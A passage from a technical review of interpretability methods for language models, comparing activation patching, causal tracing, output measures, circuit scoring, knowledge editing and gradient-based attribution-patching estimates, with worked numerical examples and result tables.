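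Zhang and Nanda suspect a more serious problem, that noise creates out-of-distribution activations and breaks the mechanism under study. Their evidence comes from the name mover heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, whose attention to the correct name averages 0.58 on clean sentences. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the attention pattern is the same with the names swapped, so the mechanism still works and produces the other answer. If noise corrupts the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

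An even split between the names doesn't prove that anything is broken, since a working mechanism might also produce one if it lacked the information about which name came twice. The four S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, provide stronger evidence of damage. When the prompts were corrupted by swapping names, restoring these heads' values gave the normalized score of 1.04 mentioned earlier. When they were corrupted with noise, restoring the values gave only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. If the noise had only removed the information that those four heads carry, restoring it should have worked.

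Noise also made one early head look harmful, although that head helps on clean sentences by signalling that a name has occurred before. It reads the noisy token vectors almost directly, which may be why noise disrupts its behaviour.

These results don't make the original peak an illusion, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is one. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, matched prompts gave sharper localization than noise did. Zhang and Nanda also accept noise as a fallback, for instance when no suitable subject has the right number of tokens.

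### Restoring several layers together

Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten layers at once and plotted each result at the middle of the window. The highest point on their MLP curve, at layer 17, is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the model. It cannot show which of those layers matters, or whether any matters by itself.

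Zhang and Nanda compared these windows with a simple alternative, restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Using noise and probability, as in the original study, they got these peaks:

| Layers in the window | Peak with joint restoration, relative to the sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

They suggest two reasons. When only one layer is clean, its neighbours keep adding corrupted outputs that can interfere with it, and a window of clean layers prevents some of this interference. Several layers may also jointly compute something that none of them can produce alone.

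The output measure can inflate the joint effect too. Suppose that only two answers compete, so that the probability of the right one depends on the logit difference LD as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{LD}}}$$

Suppose noise leaves the logit difference at −4, and restoring any one of five layers adds exactly 1, regardless of the others. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 points, so the five separate gains add up to 14.7 points. Restoring all five raises the logit difference to 1 and the probability to 73%, a gain of 71 points. The joint gain in probability is almost five times the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers do not interact, while in logit difference both totals are 5.

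This can't be the whole explanation in GPT-2 XL, because restoring layers jointly typically raised the peak by at least 20% across all combinations of window size, corruption and output measure. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to see. A result from a window describes the window as a whole.

### Probability or logit difference

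The claim about the subject's last token also depends on the output measure. Zhang and Nanda extended the five-layer windows to every token position, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

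When the prompts use matched subjects and the output measure is probability, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones. Measuring logit difference instead nearly removes this gap. When logit difference is used with noise, the middle tokens look more important than the last one.

The curve above offers one explanation. If LD starts at −4, a site that adds 2 raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and a site that adds 4 raises it by 48. The second site's effect is twice as large in logits but almost five times as large in probability, so probability exaggerates the lead of the strongest site. The measures also differ in that probability rises when the right answer gains on any other token in the vocabulary, whereas logit difference compares it with one chosen alternative. A site that indicates only that the answer is a city can raise the probability of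 "Paris" without affecting its lead over "Rome".

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which makes it hard to detect heads that suppress the right name, such as the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which put the threshold for negative effects at −0.027. In the corrupted run with swapped names, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head had to lower it almost to zero for the head to be detected. One of the two negative name movers had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected.

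Corrupting the prompt with noise left the right name with a probability of 0.13, high enough for a further drop to reveal both negative heads. When three unrelated names replaced all the names in the sentence, the right name's probability was about 0.0005, too low for a further drop to reveal either head. Logit difference still revealed both because it has no floor. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly for this reason.

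### Which word to change

Even with a good measure, patching single heads after corrupting the second "John" found only part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand. The table gives the number of heads detected in each class.

| Corruption | Measure | Name movers | Negative name movers | S-inhibition | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
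| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

No row contains more than 8 of the 13 heads, and the name movers, which write the answer, are mostly missing. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" unchanged. With this change, almost every combination of methods found all three name movers.

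Their explanation is that each change traces different information. Swapping the second name keeps both names in the sentence but changes which is the answer. Replacing the first two names changes the names themselves, so the effect concentrates in the heads that handle their identity. Neither list of heads is wrong, but a researcher who tried only one corruption would have identified a different circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words whenever the task allows it.

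### One circuit, many scores

These choices matter just as much when researchers test a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference in the original test. Miller and colleagues retested it while varying the procedure.

Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, gave consistently lower ones. Combined with the choice between average and resampled replacement values, these changes gave the circuit scores anywhere from below 0%, where its output favors the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which replaces connections at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%. Since the circuit is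 supposed to reproduce the model, a score well above 100% is no better than one well below 100%.

Even with the procedure fixed, the circuit scored higher on prompts where the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave") than on prompts where it came second ("When Mary and John went to the shops, John gave").

So did the arithmetic. Let $F$ be the logit difference of the circuit on a prompt and $M$ that of the full model. Wang and colleagues averaged first and divided afterwards, but one could also compute a percentage for each prompt and average those:

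$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{M}\right]$$

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores when they averaged percentages. The denominator is tiny when the model barely prefers the right name, which probably explains why a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

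Even without those outliers, scores varied widely across prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit falls far short and others on which it overshoots. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, and they ask researchers to report the worst cases along with the average.

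### Later traces of factual recall

Li and Janson revisited factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with a constant fitted by optimal ablation instead of adding noise to them. They then restored each part and measured what share of the lost probability it recovered, using prompts held out from the fitting.

| Attention outputs restored at the final token | With noise | With a fitted constant |
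|---|---|---|
| Highest effect of any five-layer window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average over windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The fitted constant localized effects much more sharply. The peak covered layers 30 to 34, and layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone, so a window was no longer needed to see an effect. At the subject's tokens, noise gave small positive effects for attention across layers 0 to 30, while the constant gave large effects for layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

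The higher peak is weaker evidence than it appears, because Li and Janson fitted the constant separately for each part so that restoring that part would recover as much as possible. The drop from 7.0% to 1.7% is better evidence because it occurred even though the fitting favors higher recovery. It suggests that noise gives many layers a small effect that has little to do with recall. However, these numbers are for attention, so they don't show whether the middle MLP site still appears when the fitted constant replaces noise.

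More recent studies have mostly kept the noise and tested whether the result carries over to other prompts and models. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reworded prompts about single facts in GPT-2 XL. The strongest site for "Paris" was layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the strongest site moved from layer 18 to layer 14. The demonstration covers only a handful of prompts, but it is a reason not to treat a single trace as showing where a fact is located.

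*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of several models. The early MLP site appeared in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. Yet most of that effect remained when the researchers restored the residual stream while holding those attention layers at their corrupted values. They attribute this to the second test's failure to suppress attention. A third test, which set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, again pointed to early attention.

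Another possibility is that both tests are right. Early attention may be enough to restore the fact without being the only route, as in the OR network described earlier. The zeroing test is weak evidence for either view, because zeroing early layers can damage a model in ways unrelated to facts.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the MLP site again in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen also showed a smaller early attention effect. They also found it in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one. Their peaks were lower and more spread out, even for facts on which the models were equally confident.

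Park and Jo checked the result in LLaDA and Dream with two other methods, a gradient-based score and zeroing the MLP outputs. Both ranked the layers in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.98. All three rankings used ten-layer windows, which smooth the curves and make high correlations easier to get. The tracing still used noise and probability, the choices Zhang and Nanda objected to, so these results replicate the original finding without addressing that objection.

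### Does the traced location show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had tested their hypothesis with an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of a single middle MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the layer stores the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work better where the trace is stronger. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, traced each one, and edited it at nine different layers in turn. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

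$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}$$

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

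ROME's scores may have varied too little across layers for causal tracing to explain much. They were 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variance, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edited model has to give the true answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. The overall result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and localization by zeroing activations.

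Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from editing, about where the model carries information during a run, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They do not conclude from the mismatch that causal tracing is wrong. Such an override is plausible because the residual stream sums the layers' contributions. If several layers together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit elsewhere that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" outweighs them, wherever the original fact was stored. They hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something similar for the middle MLP layers. On this view, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it normally does.

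*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes a stronger case against editing as a test of localization, using truthfulness instead of facts. An earlier method had picked 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B because a simple classifier could separate true from false answers using those heads' activations. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked far less well, which looks like good evidence of localization.

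Wang and Veitch then used a fine-tuning objective to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all layers, but so did many of the random sets. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as the full fine-tuning, none of which the classifier would have picked. The selected heads' original advantage came largely from the type of edit. A fitted edit can write a new signal into the residual stream from almost anywhere, so its success is weak evidence of where the model's own signal comes from. Truthfulness may still have a location, but this kind of evidence cannot establish one.

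Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, blame the localization method instead. Causal tracing measures only effects on the final output, and they suspect that such methods favour the parts that extract and format an answer over those that look it up. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they searched for the lookup step using the models' intermediate states. For facts about athletes, they chose the MLP layers where a simple classifier abruptly became able to identify the athlete's sport from those states.

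They then fine-tuned only the selected parts, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal across localization methods. Fine-tuning the parts chosen by output-based tracing often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question became multiple choice, and the old answers were harder to bring back by retraining on half of the edited facts. These results partly answer Hase and colleagues, because localization did help when the goal was a lasting change rather than a new answer to one prompt. They are also evidence against using causal tracing to find the layers that matter for such a change.

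Park and Jo found that the mismatch also depends on the model. Across layers, causal tracing and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers well past those that tracing identified. The LLaDA result is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts at a given layer. Tracing can find the region where edits generally work best and still fail to predict which layer suits a particular fact. For their own edits, Park and Jo tried every window of four layers instead of relying on the traces. The best windows were layers 1–4 in LLaMA-3, 4–7 in LLaDA and Dream, and 7–10 in Qwen2.5.

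## When can a gradient estimate stand in for a measured patch?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every part tested. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the neurons of a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count about 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B reads a 1,024-token prompt, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each activation, for all of them at once.

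### A straight-line estimate

Let $a$ be a part's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$ the change that a patch makes. Write $M(a)$ for the output measure as a function of this one activation, with the rest of the clean run free to respond. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives the rate at which the output measure changes as each number in the activation changes. If that rate stayed constant all the way from $a$ to $a'$, the effect would be

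$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

This is the attribution patching estimate. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $\delta$ for every part, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives every gradient, so the method takes three passes for any number of parts. Patching $N$ parts takes $N + 2$ forward passes, or 146 for the heads of GPT-2 small.

The gradient estimate is exact when the output measure changes linearly with the activation. For a nonlinear case, suppose the output is the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ of a single activation $z$. Its slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and about 0.0025 at $z = \pm 6$.

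- A patch moves one part from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The estimate is 0.0025 × (−12) = −0.030, so a part that decides the output seems to do almost nothing.
- A patch moves another part from 0 to −6. The output falls from 0.5 to 0.002, a change of −0.498. The estimate is 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5, three times too large and more than a sigmoid can change at all.

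The part that starts at 6 has twice the measured effect of the part that starts at 0, but its estimated effect is about 50 times smaller. The estimate also depends on which run the gradient is taken from. At the corrupted value, −6, the slope is so small that the estimated effect of the part that starts at 0 drops from 1.5 to 0.015.

### Why the estimate fails in real models

An attention head compares a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each position it can read, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score. If a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one token, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the patch would move the head's attention elsewhere.

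A gradient estimate can also fail when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises the output measure by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The opposition between layers described in the discussion of self-repair creates this situation.

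Nonlinearity anywhere downstream can also make the gradient estimate less accurate, and the error is generally greater for larger changes. Nanda found the estimate particularly poor for the whole residual stream, where normalization makes the response far from linear, and for GPT-2 small's first MLP block.

Gradient estimates are useless for some output measures. The KL divergence from the intact model's output, for example, is at its minimum of zero in the intact run, so its gradient there is zero for every part.

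A gradient estimate that matches measured patching effects in one model may not match them in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that control robots from images and text. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. For changes to direction words, the estimated effect was positive and the largest of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

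### Repairing attention and cancellation: AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* to find the parts that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. It works as follows.

1. Run both prompts and save the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. For each query, recompute the attention weights using the corrupted query and the clean keys. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output measure with respect to those weights. This replaces the straight-line estimate of the softmax with its actual response and keeps the approximation only for what comes after.
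3. Do the same for each key. The query and key corrections together cost less than two extra forward passes.
4. Choose a layer and set the gradient that flows back through its output to zero, then recompute every estimate. Repeat for each layer and average the absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries the opposing effect breaks the cancellation. This step, called GradDrop, adds one backward pass per layer.
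5. Rank the parts by estimated effect and measure the top ones with ordinary patches. Measurement exposes any part whose importance the estimate exaggerated.

An important part that never reaches the top of the list would still go unnoticed, so a statistical check patches random subsets of the remaining parts. For each part, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. If effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the part's own effect, and a significance test gives an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. The check is less reliable where parts are redundant.

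In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important neurons and attention parts with far fewer runs than patching everything. It missed a small minority, and AtP\* found some of these. On a factual prompt in the largest model, most of the improvement for attention came from the query and key correction. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They therefore recommend full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the query and key correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They evaluated the rankings but did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

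### Estimating connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of $v$. The method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

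On the task of completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that EAP overstates effects about twofold. That inference is weak because scatter also flattens a fitted line, and this $R^2$ would produce about the same slope if the scores and the measured effects had similar spreads. Their better evidence comes from a few outlying edges. When they moved one edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the output measure rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. EAP was still about as good as a search with measured patches at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand, which suggests that a rough ranking is often enough for that purpose.

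Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed flat gradients by averaging over several points. Their method, EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), blends the token vectors $x$ and $x'$ of the two prompts in $m$ steps:

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

The gradient was computed on blends of the two prompts, in five steps from one to the other. If an edge matters for the difference between the prompts, its gradient should be non-zero somewhere between them. The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt.

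GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP block. EAP-IG avoided this error. Over six tasks, its scores correlated above 0.8 with measured effects, always higher than EAP's, but its errors were not consistently smaller. It ranked the top 50 or so edges more accurately than EAP, but the full set less accurately. On IOI, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen from measured patches passed 80%.

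A circuit from EAP-IG can also score better than one from measured patches. On a task about word categories, the KL version found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully matched the model's performance, while no circuit based on measured patches did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have left out heads that work against the right answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers often use KL divergence to judge the finished circuit, so using it to choose the edges optimizes for the test. Good circuit scores are therefore weak evidence that a method estimates single patches accurately.

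Taking one gradient halfway between the two activations takes less compute than averaging, and is exact if the response is a parabola. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), midpoint gradients gave estimates close to the measured effect of patching the whole state where the model reads out its answer. In the sigmoid example, however, the midpoint between 6 and −6 is the steepest point of the curve, so the estimate of −3 overstates the effect.

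### Replacing the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in activation but multiply it by a different coefficient. Their method, relevance patching, works backward through the network, treating parts of each nonlinear step as constants. It holds the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed. For an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, it holds the factor fixed. The coefficient is then $\Phi(x)$, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve, instead of the local slope. The number of passes stays the same.

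On 100 IOI prompts in eight models, relevance patching agreed better with measured patches than attribution patching did. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the estimated effects could still be the wrong size. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. One reason may be that relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, so it misses how one head changes where another attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers by changing where they attend.

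### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the leading part of the error. Adding the next term of the Taylor series gives

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation, and $\Phi(\delta)$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the change. The Hessian is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which an extra backward pass supplies.

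The curvature in $H$ comes from everything downstream of the patched part. Zhang and Wang found it to be 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%. A correction limited to the patched part can therefore miss most of the curvature.

For large changes, one correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and correction at each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. They also define a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

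$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

The sigmoid example shows what each method can and can't repair.

| Method | From 6 to −6 | From 0 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured patch | −0.995 | −0.498 |
| Attribution patching | −0.030 | −1.500 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | −0.984 | −0.646 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | −0.206 | −1.500 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | −0.991 | −0.508 |

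The reliability score is about 6 for the move from 6 to −6, which is a clear warning. For the move from 0 to −6, the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, but the score is exactly zero because a sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

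Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | 1-step correction | 5-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
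| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Here integrated gradients interpolates one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG, which interpolates the whole input. Zhang and Wang estimate that this per-head method takes about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B.

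Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, part of the IOI circuit, ranks 7th by measured effect (0.765) but 27th by attribution patching (0.174). One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it for checking.

The error on the factual tasks is harder to explain. Integrating the gradient along a single head's path should converge on that head's measured effect, yet the error in Gemma-2-2B stayed at 41%. On Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 steps did not reduce the error. This suggests that something other than curvature causes much of the remaining error, and that the estimates and the measured patches may not compute quite the same quantity.

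Cost is a more basic objection. Correcting one part in isolation takes at least two backward passes, while patching it takes one forward pass and has no error. The correction saves time only if one computation serves many parts. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on Pythia-410M. However, when all parts change together, the term for part $i$ becomes

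$$\tfrac12\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

This sum includes interactions between part $i$ and every other part, which do not belong to the effect of patching part $i$ alone.

### Correcting estimates from a few measured patches

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use measured patches to learn how gradient estimates go wrong. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another. The errors also tended to have the same sign.

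Their method, Guided-AP, needs only one pair of prompts. For an MLP layer with a budget of 256 measured patches, it works like this.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight neurons from each.
3. Take the median error of these 64 neurons and add it to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
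4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The main baseline uses the same running time to measure the effects with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates unchanged. Guided-AP had 17–26% lower error than this baseline on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower in Qwen3-32B. The sample used to correct the estimates has to be representative. Shifting the estimates by the median error of the 256 largest ones increased the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

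The next table compares methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The second-order and integrated-gradient methods refined only the 256 largest estimates.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
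| AtP\* and measuring the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Measuring all 14,336 neurons took less time than applying the five-step correction to 256 of them, partly because the graphics card can run many patches in one batch. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 measured patches. On this evidence, the second-order analysis is more useful for understanding the error than for removing it.

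The table also shows that most of the error in this layer, unlike in the GPT-2 demonstration, is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. A shared shift therefore helps, while perfecting the estimates for 256 neurons removes little of the error. But the uncorrected error was already under 2%, and both Guided-AP and its baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction reduces the error without changing which neurons a researcher would identify as most important.

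A second version of Guided-AP learns each attention head's typical error from 50 earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. On factual prompts, this lowered the error of the averages by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. The method measured only heads with large estimates on each prompt, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on others. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it saves more computation than it uses after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

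### Screening and concentration

The estimate works best for small units, and it matters where the experimenter takes the gradient. Zhang and Wang report these median errors for Pythia-410M:

| Unit | Attribution patching | After 1-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
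| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Kramár and colleagues note that patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same measured effect, because one value determines the other. The gradient estimate is about eight times less accurate before the function, because it must also approximate the function. For whole layers or the residual stream, there are usually few enough sites to patch them all.

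Gradient estimates can have a low median error but large errors for the heads that matter most, so the number of heads shortlisted for measurement should depend on the task. On IOI, the top five heads by attribution patching included 88% of the measured top five in GPT-2 small and 78% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual prompts, the overlap was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Pythia-410M, so a researcher who measured only the five heads with the highest estimates would miss most of the measured top five.

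A claim about how concentrated a function is requires accurate effect sizes as well as a correct ranking. Suppose ten neurons in a layer of 10,000 have an effect of 0.1 each, and the other 9,990 have an effect of 0.0001 each. The top ten then account for half of the total. If the estimate is too low by 0.0001 for every neuron, they seem to account for all of it, and if it is too high by the same amount, for only a third. The ranking is the same in all three cases. Because the errors of many neurons often share a sign, measuring only the top of the list can't detect this problem, but measuring a random sample of the low-ranked neurons can. In Guided-AP, 64 measurements per layer were enough to estimate the shared error.

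## What changes when the unit is a neuron, a head or a layer?

How concentrated a function appears also depends on which unit the researcher counts. Suppose a task in GPT-2 small relies on 30 MLP neurons, three in each of ten layers. They make up 0.08% of the model's MLP neurons but are spread across 10 of its 12 MLP blocks, or 83%. If all 30 were in one layer, the share of neurons would be the same, but the share of blocks would fall to 8%.

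### What each unit bundles together

Ablating an MLP block in GPT-2 small removes the output of 3,072 neurons at once, whatever tasks they contribute to. The measured effect is their net effect, so if some of the neurons together add 3 to the right answer's logit and others together subtract 3, the block appears to do nothing.

A single attention head can also do several jobs. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes one that continues sequences, for example by predicting "Second" after "First", and also completes acronyms. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the ten learned features most associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of what the features mean, and about a fifth of the features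 they sampled had no clear interpretation.

Even a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as

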